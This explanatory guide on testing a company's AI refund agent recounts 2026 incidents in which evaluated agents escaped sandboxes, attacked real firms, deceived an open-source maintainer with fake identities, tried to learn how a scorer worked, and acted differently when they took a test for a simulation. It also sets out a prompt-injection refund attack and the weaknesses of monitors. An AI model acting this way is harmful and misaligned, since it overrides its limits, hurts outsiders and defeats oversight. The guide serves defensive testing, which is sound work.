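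*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission worked together to try out methods for testing agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two unnamed models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with 132 simulated tools per language. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid an injection in a file or web page, and others were harmless but easy to carry out unsafely. Two other models and human annotators judged the results.

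Some of the public test sets the institutes drew on used a language model to simulate the tools. The simulated replies varied from run to run, and the institutes wanted to compare languages fairly, so they wrote these tools by hand. On average, the larger model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the smaller one in about 23 per cent.

Faults in the simulated tools could push these figures in either direction. A simulated GitHub search didn't accept a common search format that works on the real site, and agents kept using it. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks ended in an execution failure, and the scoring counted such failures as unsafe for some types of task. Other faults made agents look safer. Some injections were so unrealistic that the agents copied them as ordinary text, which counted as a pass.

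Some agents also recognised that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and applied for a US Social Security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In English, annotators found at least two such cases for the larger model and five for the smaller one. An agent that carries out a request because it seems to be an exercise might refuse the same request in live use.

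Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language once and did not repeat the tasks with real tools, so their results show how simulated tools can distort a test but not by how much. They recommend tools that follow the conventions of the real platforms, partly to reduce errors and partly to make the simulation harder to recognise. The second aim is difficult. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own runs, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4 per cent of live conversations.

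### Checks before the first attack

The team first checks that every tool points to its test endpoint. They can start by reading the settings, but a harmless call is better evidence. For example, they can create an order number that exists only in the test database and request a one-cent refund on it through the agent's own tool. If the refund appears in the test log, the call reached the test endpoint. If the reply is "order not found", the tool may be connected to production, but no money has moved. The email tool, the memory store and the link to the billing agent each need a similar check.

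The second is that the copy contains no real credentials. The PocketOS agent found its key in an unrelated file, so the search for credentials has to cover everything the agent can read, including old logs, program code and notes in its memory. All six models in *ClawsBench* probed their surroundings, for example by listing system settings or trying to open databases directly. Li and colleagues counted 1,471 direct calls to local services by GPT-5.4 in one harness and 25 in another. Removing a tool from the agent's list offers little protection if the agent can do the same thing another way. When the institutes in the joint exercise removed a tool for running Python programs, the agents ran Python from the command line.

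The third is that the agent can complete every task by its intended route. In the UK-led cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, two models attempted 79 hacking puzzles ten times each. Both failed one puzzle every time because it required a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, although the file opened normally in a web browser. In another, the instructions named "encrypt.txt" when the file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. Many of those puzzles were still solvable by another route, so the faults did not necessarily cause the failures. Seah and colleagues recommend verifying that success is possible on every task and considering whether to exclude results where the environment caused the failure.

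For the retailer, this means processing an ordinary refund for a broken kettle, from the customer's first message to the confirmation email. The testers should then send a harmful request, such as a $5,000 refund, straight to the refund tool. The tool should respond as the live payment system would, and the request should appear in the log. Otherwise, if the team later records no successful attacks, the reason could be a fault in the test copy rather than the agent's resistance to them. Both checks are worth repeating whenever someone changes a tool.

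## How agents under test reached real systems in 2026

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents under test had attacked real systems unrelated to the tests. At OpenAI, agents broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At Anthropic, agents used an internet connection left open by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given its agents internet access, but had not told them what they must not do with it.

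EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026), an article from a legal-technology group, argues that different controls failed in each incident disclosed that summer, so the incidents should not be read as one repeated failure. It also describes a misconfiguration at Meta much like Anthropic's and an overly broad list of permitted addresses at Moonshot AI.

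All of these were cyber evaluations. To find the limits of what the models could do, the testers asked them to break into something and switched off safeguards that would normally stop them. A retailer reviewing its own refund agent does neither, so only some of the lessons apply.

### OpenAI: a break-out from isolation

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a specified software weakness and retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves it succeeded. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in its own isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents could reach one shared service, Artifactory, which supplied software packages and could fetch them from the internet.

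OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that detect and block dangerous cyber activity. It also ran the test without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. Its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not cover these evaluations. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

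OpenAI gives research models shorter, more generic instructions than its products. The product instructions encourage an agent to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments after the incident, using the product instructions and harness reduced the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems by more than 99 per cent. However, several agents had written in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and some refused to take part for that reason.

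On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They also used Artifactory to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected production credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also used leaked credentials to enter accounts on other services. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

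OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

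Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert, about suspicious activity inside OpenAI, came on 19 July, eight days after the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers. Investigators connected that activity to the breach on 20 July, when recovered credentials matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

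There had been earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how much this mattered. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they advised did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

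OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded some of them for cheating and for probing their surroundings. The tasks also contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". OpenAI also blames missing safeguards and its own slow escalation. It estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

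Wijk and colleagues provide good evidence of what the agents did, but not of how OpenAI responded. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full transcripts. They had to analyse most of these with AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information and set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own investigation. The account of the missed warnings therefore relies on what OpenAI reported, although the company had little reason to invent them.

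### Anthropic: a connection nobody knew was open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, all in environments that a contractor, Irregular, had built.

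Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a flag. The machines had internet access, although the prompt described the environment as a simulation without it. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew about the connection until July. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses to prevent misuse, but the models still had their safety training.

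The most serious harm came from a scenario in which the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not easily reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company, took credentials and entered a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and continued. In another scenario, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public Python package registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

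The earliest of these three incidents dated from April but went undetected until July, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped its cyber evaluations the same day and identified all three incidents by the next day. This quick search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found a fourth incident in that set, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

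Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the shared company name, which it attributes to "human oversight" because Irregular's background check had missed the real website. Irregular had given the agents the target's internal addresses but did not tell them to leave everything else alone. It says nobody noticed because the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking exercise are full of suspicious activity by design. An alarm triggered by signs of attack would go off all the time, so one triggered by an address outside the exercise would be more useful, but Irregular evidently did not have one that worked.

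ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* notes that, besides Anthropic's test environments, Irregular ran those in Meta's incident and in a separate one involving OpenAI's models. Irregular treats all the public disclosures as one underlying issue and gives no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several intrusions a single incident. He also pointed out that rechecking names before each run, Irregular's remedy, helps only if the real website appeared after Irregular had designed the test. Irregular does not say when the website appeared.

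### AISI: open access without stated limits

AISI ran one of its cyber challenges 122 times, with seven models and two simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it. AISI also disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. Both choices were common practice at the time. The agents' instructions did not forbid them to use the internet against outsiders or to deceive people, because AISI assumed that models with safety training did not need to be told.

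In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to real people. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them.

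AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on the vigilance of people who had never agreed to take part.

The unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and within about an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was much faster than at OpenAI or Anthropic, partly through luck. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself, and an agent that sent the same data by an ordinary route might have gone unnoticed for longer.

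The agents never tried to break out of AISI's isolated environment, and didn't need to, because they had open internet access. AISI attributes their misbehaviour to this access, their persistence, the difficulty of the task and the missing instructions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. The prompt can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where agents had everything they needed. AISI also admits that it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

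### Why the counts are not rates

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and AISI's 10 in 122 is about 1 in 12. The two fractions measure different things, so the nearly 2,000-fold difference between them is not a valid comparison of how likely agents were to misbehave at each organization.

Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system, whereas AISI counted unsanctioned actions, most of which failed. AISI's worst case might not count by Anthropic's standard, since the maintainer rejected the code. Anthropic's total would probably be higher if it included every failed attempt on an outside system.

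The totals differ just as much. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered many different evaluations, and an agent that solves an easy exercise in a few minutes has no reason to look elsewhere. AISI's 122 runs were all attempts at hard challenges with the internet open, and more than a third used Mythos 5, the model that caused most of the trouble. Anthropic's later search found seven runs in 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. That rate is almost 3,000 times lower than Anthropic's first, although no model had behaved any better. The rate fell because the company searched more transcripts, most of which had nothing to do with hacking.

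The runs were not independent either. Four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same company because of the same name clash, and a different name would probably have reduced the six to two. At AISI, some agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

Comparing models within AISI's test is fairer, because they faced similar conditions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). These figures apply only to two challenges, in one week, with the safeguards off. Someone planning a test can't use any of these figures to estimate the risk of their own set-up.

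### Operational error or model behaviour

Anthropic's explanation changed over the summer. On 30 July it described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means whether a model reliably does what its developers intend, including respecting limits. Anthropic argued that the models had received false information and acted reasonably on it. A model that believes the internet is part of an exercise will treat a real company as a legitimate target.

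By 31 August, Anthropic had named two faults in the models, as well as the operational one, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In its September reassessment, Anthropic called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

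The dispute is largely about whether Mythos 5 honestly mistook the internet for a simulation. If it did, accurate information should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by restarting the model from points in the original transcript and changing what it saw. When researchers added signs that the systems were real just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replies acknowledging that the systems might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The model still continued with out-of-bounds actions about 45 per cent of the time, the same as without the signs. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence from the run separately, judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1 per cent of its steps.

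Other results fit the July account better. Mythos 5 never continued the upload by its original route when the output included an explicit statement that a host was live on the public internet. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped it 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before the next step, but only 40 per cent when given three turns earlier. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Clear instructions would therefore have helped, though not reliably over a run lasting many hours.

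The reassessment also weakens the July account's most reassuring claim, that the newest model had stopped by itself. When Anthropic reran that model from the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases. These experiments are limited because they used edited transcripts instead of live runs, and other models graded many of the results. The September account is still more credible than the July one, because Anthropic had more to gain from blaming the set-up than from blaming its own model.

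AISI's position shifted in the same direction. In August it said its evidence on what the agents believed was mixed. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described experiments in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often claimed, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar but less pronounced problems. The researchers advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

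Anthropic published its own study of the AISI incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the company considered the model's behaviour severe. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Anthropic's September experiments could not settle that question. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of simulated exercises, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated.

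METR has published a review of only OpenAI's case. In September, Anthropic announced that METR had agreed to investigate the company's four incidents, initially over eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its case.

The evidence so far points to both faulty isolation and the models' behaviour, in proportions that differ between incidents. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and the same is very likely true of AISI's. At OpenAI, the agents defeated isolation that was in place, so the models' behaviour explains more. Testers usually can't retrain the model, so they have to plan for its existing behaviour. AISI (2026) partly blames the model but also concludes that evaluation environments have to prevent harm whether or not the model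 behaves as expected.

### What applies to a review of a company's own agent

The OpenAI case is the least relevant to the retailer. The retailer's refund agent has no instruction to hack anything, keeps its normal safeguards and does not spend a day on one problem, so it is very unlikely to discover an unknown flaw in the software that contains it. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

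This reassurance doesn't apply to the tester's own tools. If the retailer hires a firm that uses another AI agent to attack the refund agent, the attacking agent resembles the ones in these incidents because it has a hacking task, probably fewer safeguards, and a reason to look for another way in when the intended one fails.

The mistakes in Anthropic's case can cause harm without any hacking skill, and people running an ordinary review can easily repeat them. A contractor and a client each assumed something about the internet connection, and nobody tested it. The retailer could make the same mistake with the firm that builds its test copy. Test data can also cause a similar clash of names. If someone invents a customer called Anna Price and gives her a plausible address at a public email provider, a real Anna Price may receive the test agent's messages. Using addresses at a domain the retailer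 owns avoids this.

Impossible tasks are another risk. At OpenAI, agents that could not solve their task looked for other ways to complete it, and the faulty prompts at AISI may have had a similar effect. If the mock refund tool in a test copy rejects every request, the agent may try to pay the customer some other way. The previous section recommended checking that each task works as intended to keep results accurate, and this check also makes the test safer.

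The retailer can also learn from OpenAI's missed warnings. The staff who received the June alert found the right evaluation and still let it run. A review needs someone who has the authority to stop an evaluation and knows what normal activity looks like, and the retailer's testers are more likely to know this than its security staff.

### The pauses in testing

OpenAI's first pause, from 5 to 7 July, lasted only long enough to repair the damage and block the known flaws. After linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, it blocked ExploitGym entirely. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful actions, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold, and some other research was slowly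 restarting under stricter controls.

Anthropic briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations and paused those run by outside partners for longer. Both were running again by 31 August. It also suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed at the end of August, waiting for staff to review them by hand. Irregular disabled the evaluation whose name clashed.

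AISI stopped all related evaluations on 28 July and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It also began looking for earlier cases it might have missed. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It has since resumed cyber evaluations, including those of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic requires all partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to rules on isolation, scope and monitoring before they resume testing.

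## Restricting what the test and the testers can reach

After its incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that it needed several. When that configuration was wrong, nothing else kept the models off the internet. A team testing an agent can add more barriers, and should choose ones that still work if another fails.

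Instructions to the agent are the easiest barrier to set up and the weakest. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance dated 12 November 2026, cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic's later experiments support this, since a reminder about scope stopped Mythos 5 far less often when it came three turns early. Instructions are even less reliable in a security review, because the testers are trying to make the agent ignore them. An attack that overrides a rule on refunds may also override a rule against touching production systems.

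*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the AI Security Institute, introduces free tools for testing agents and divides isolation into three parts: the tools a model may use, the computer it runs on, and the network it can reach. The retailer's refund agent can't run programs of its own, so limits on its tools and network access matter most. An attacking agent that writes and runs code also needs strong isolation from the computer it runs on. For high-risk tests, the toolkit includes full virtual machines, each with its own operating system.

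### Separate accounts and identities

The test agent needs its own account with the order database, the mail server, the payment company and the billing agent. If someone connects it to the live order database by mistake, the login fails because that database has no such account. Separate accounts also let the retailer tell test refunds from real ones in its records.

In its earlier guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys. It also recommends keeping a registry of approved agents and refusing any agent or key not listed there.

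The barrier between the test and live systems usually fails when a developer in a hurry copies the live agent's settings, including its account, into the test copy. The live systems then treat the test copy as the live agent. The guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent whose identity an attacker takes over. Because the attacker acts under a trusted name, the audit logs look legitimate and nobody notices for some time.

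To check the separation, the team tries to log in to each production system with the test accounts and confirms that every attempt fails. It should also compare the registry with the agents actually running, since a forgotten test copy may still have a working account.

### Minimal permissions

Permissions limit what an account can do once it has logged in. A realistic copy of the agent needs the live agent's permissions on the test systems and no permissions on anything else. Testers' accounts often have more permissions than they need. For example, someone who writes injections doesn't need to be able to change the network rules or delete logs.

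Permissions tend to grow, for example when an engineer grants the test agent extra rights to repair a mock tool and forgets to remove them, or when a program checks permissions only at start-up. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends having a central service check every request and barring agents from changing their own privileges. A permission can also allow more than its name suggests, as with the PocketOS key that Crane had created to manage web addresses.

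Reading the settings would not have revealed that fault, so the team has to try something the account should not be able to do. The attempt must be harmless if it succeeds. For example, rather than trying to delete the live order database, the team could put a dummy record in it and see whether the test account can read or change that record.

### Short-lived credentials in a vault

A vault is a service that stores keys and passwords and releases them only to programs that prove their identity. With a vault, developers don't need to paste keys into settings files, where an agent might find them. The AWS guidance covers both fixed passwords stored in its vault and credentials that a small program creates on request. Customers should replace these passwords and credentials after each round of testing and check the vault's access log for unauthorised use.

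Giving keys a short life limits the damage if one leaks. Someone who finds an 8-hour key in a report has at most 1/270 as long to use it as they would with a 90-day key. Short lives do little against an agent that already holds the key, since the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds.

It is safer if the agent never holds the key. Anthropic asks outside testers to keep the keys for its models outside the test environment. The AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, suits this rule because the program that contacts the model runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. The retailer can do the same for payments with a proxy, a program between the agent and the payment company that adds the test key to each request. The agent then can't leak the key, although it can still misuse the connection by requesting refunds that the proxy allows.

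Replacing a key fails if the old one still works, often because someone feared that cancelling it would break another program. After each round, a tester should try the old key and confirm that the service rejects it.

### Egress control

Egress control uses the network to restrict which outside addresses a system can contact. The safest version blocks every address except those on a short list. For the retailer's test copy, the list might contain only the model provider and the payment company's test service. If an attacker then injected an instruction to fetch a web address containing a customer's details, the network would block the request even if the agent obeyed.

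Denying access by default also blocks routes that nobody thought of. One of the agents in the AISI incident used Tor, an anonymity network, to get around restrictions at GitHub, the code-hosting site. A short list of permitted addresses would have prevented this even if the team hadn't foreseen it, because Tor would not have been on the list.

Each service on the list needs its own check for onward connections, because OpenAI's agents escaped through Artifactory, a service they had permission to use. Permitted connections can also reveal more than the team expects. The AI Security Institute's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. At first the researchers blocked all outside access except connections to language models through internal proxies, and asked the agent to learn what it could about its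 surroundings. It identified the institute, worked out an employee's full name and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information.

That agent had instructions to snoop, so the result shows what an agent could find but not what an ordinary agent would look for. It still gives the retailer a reason to keep employees' names and internal addresses out of the test copy where possible.

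In the basic check, which takes minutes, someone tries to contact an outside address that the retailer owns from inside the test environment. The attempt should fail. Anthropic asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation, a sensible precaution because one changed setting can reopen the connection. It also wants them to have the model under test look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. If the model gets out, it must stop and report it. During these tests, people supervise closely, the internet stays disconnected, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.

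Anthropic recommends doing this at length before an evaluation, which may involve thousands of runs, because even a rare escape becomes more likely over that many runs. The connection check is probably enough for an agent that sells kettles. A firm that brings its own attacking agent should do the longer exercise.

### Live monitoring that can stop a run

The other barriers permit some actions that are outside the agreed scope of the test. For example, the test agent may have access to every record in a test database, although the testers have agreed to leave one group of records alone. A live monitor compares the agent's actions with the agreed scope. Anthropic asks evaluators to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, using fixed rules or another model. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should end it and alert a person.

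The monitor Anthropic built for its own evaluations blocks a suspicious action before the tool call runs, then ends the task and alerts a person. For any tool that spends money or deletes records, a monitor has to block first, because the action can finish before a person responds. AISI's one-hour response in July was quick by human standards, but a refund takes about a second.

False alarms are the main drawback of a monitor that can stop a run. If it wrongly stops 1 harmless action in 1,000, a customer-service run with 20 actions has about a 2 per cent chance of ending early (1 − 0.999^20), which the testers would hardly notice. An attacking agent's run with 500 actions has about a 39 per cent chance, and most of the runs that finished would be short. The team would then know little about what the agent does late in a long task. People also stop trusting a monitor that raises many alarms.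 At Anthropic, reviewers of training environments dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning may also become less effective. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The retailer should therefore start with rules that need no interpretation, such as ending any run that requests an order number outside the test database. A second model can look for subtler problems.

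To check the monitor, a tester makes the agent request an order number reserved for this test. The run should end, and the person on duty should get a message. The tester should also record how long each took.

### Logs the agent cannot change

Logs let the team reconstruct what an agent did and find incidents that nobody noticed at the time, as Anthropic did, although they don't block the agent's actions. The agent must not be able to edit them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents from the logs so that they can't write to them, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. In one of its hypothetical cases, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

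A complete log is of little use if nobody reads it. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. A random 1 per cent sample of Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six bad ones (1 − 0.99^6). It is much better to search every run automatically and have a person read what the search flags, though long runs produce large, repetitive logs.

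Logs can also have gaps, because a tool may do things that the agent's log doesn't record. To find them, the retailer can compare the agent's log with an independent record, such as the list of refunds in the payment company's test account. If a refund appears in only one of them, either the logging is incomplete or something else is using the account.

### A shutdown procedure that someone has tried

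The Australian Signals Directorate's list of key actions includes testing emergency shutdown procedures and making sure that operators can isolate systems or stop a test. The directorate also recommends credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

Stopping an agent takes more than closing its program. If the retailer's tester stops only the customer-service agent, the billing agent may still process requests it has received, and some harnesses restart automatically after a crash. A better procedure is to revoke the test credentials first, which stops every agent that uses them, then cut the network connection and stop the programs. The team should keep the machine's disk and memory intact, because deleting the environment destroys the evidence.

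Access is much easier to revoke when the test copy has its own accounts. If it shares a payment key with the live shop, revoking the key also stops real refunds, so the person on duty will hesitate to do it.

Shutdowns most often fail for human reasons. The only person with the right password may be on holiday, or the person who sees the alert may be unsure whether they are allowed to stop the run, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in June. A drill exposes these problems. Someone starts a harmless run and, without warning, asks the person on duty to stop it. The log then shows when the agent took its last action, which matters more than when the person pressed the button.

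### One attempted refund, layer by layer

Suppose a developer pasted the shop's live payment key into a troubleshooting note that the test agent can read, and the search for credentials missed it. A tester hides an instruction in an order's delivery notes, telling the agent to find a payment key and use it to refund $5,000 to a certain card. The model finds the key and follows the instruction.

The agent first tries the refund tool. The tool has no field for a key, because the proxy outside the environment adds the test key. The request to refund $5,000 on a $40 order therefore goes to the payment company's test service, which refuses it.

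The attack would end there if the agent had only its intended tools. But suppose a developer left a command-line tool in the test copy while fixing a fault. The agent can then write its own request containing the live key and send it directly to the payment company's live service. Minimal permissions should have prevented this, and comparing the copy's tools with the live agent's would have revealed the extra tool.

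The request then reaches the network's egress rules. If the live service has its own address, the connection fails because that address is not on the allowed list. But some payment companies use the same address for test and live requests and tell them apart only by the key. Address rules can't block only the live requests in that case, so the retailer has to force all payment traffic through the proxy and have the proxy replace the key in each request with the test key.

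The monitor should block the call before the network controls do, since it can recognise the format of a live key in a tool call. It also ends the run and alerts the tester on duty. If every barrier on the test side fails, the remaining protection is in production. The payment company may let the retailer restrict the live key to the shop's own servers, and it will probably refuse to refund more than the customer paid.

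No money has moved, but the retailer still has to replace the live key. The model has read it, so the key is now in the transcript and has gone to the model provider. The testers should also record that the attack succeeded against the agent, not only that it was blocked. The agent followed a stranger's instruction, and the live version might do the same with fewer barriers around it.

A team can rehearse the whole sequence with a decoy key that has the right format but isn't linked to any account. It could then switch off the barriers one at a time to see whether the next one works, since a working first barrier would otherwise hide faults in the rest.

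Several barriers give more protection when their failures are unrelated. If three barriers each fail independently in 1 case in 50, all three fail together in 1 case in 125,000. But if one engineer wrote the tool list, the address list and the monitor's rules from the same mistaken document, all three could fail together in nearly 1 case in 50. Having a second person write one of them reduces that risk and takes little extra effort.

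### People's access to production

The barriers around the agent do little good if a tester's laptop can reach both the test copy and the live shop. The tester might run a command in the wrong window, and an attacking agent on that laptop could use whatever access the tester has. Outside testers working on a copy normally need no access to production, though the retailer's own engineers sometimes need it, for example to compare the copy's settings with the live agent's.

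The usual remedy is to remove standing access, which is access a person holds even when they aren't using it. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or model weights (the files that make up a trained model) as part of a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026.

An engineer without standing access has to request temporary access, giving the reason, the system and the time needed, such as an hour to read the live agent's settings. Once a second person approves the request, the access system issues a credential that expires when the hour is up. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends similar controls for agents, with credentials for high-impact actions issued only when needed and human approval where an error would have serious consequences. It says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide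 which actions need approval. Likewise, engineers shouldn't be able to exempt their own requests from approval.

A second person's approval protects against a stolen account and against one person's mistake, but only if the approver reads the request. Someone who receives 40 requests a day will soon approve them all without reading them. The retailer can check for this by occasionally submitting a request that should be refused, such as one for write access to the order database with "testing" as the only reason. It can also count how many requests approvers have refused in the past few months. If they have refused none, either the engineers are very careful about what they request or the approvers aren't reading the requests.

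If payments stop working at two in the morning and the approver is asleep, the engineer on duty still has to get in. Many companies keep an emergency account for this, often called "break-glass" access after the glass cover on a fire alarm. It works without approval, but using it immediately alerts other staff and records everything the engineer does. Someone else then reviews that record, usually on the next working day, and the retailer replaces the credential. The danger is that engineers gradually start using the account because it is convenient. If they use it every week, the ordinary process is probably too slow and needs fixing.

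Staff can also weaken a test's protections without touching production. Anthropic is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the company now requires. The retailer could similarly let only one or two people change the test copy's address list and require a second person to approve each change.

### Controls adopted after the 2026 incidents

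The rules that Anthropic set for its testing partners on 31 August require sandbox checks, live monitoring and a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection, by default, is to the model. Partners must also confirm that each task is solvable and state the scope in every prompt. When an evaluation of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally. The rules don't apply to customers using models with the normal safeguards, so the retailer doesn't have to follow them, though most would suit its review.

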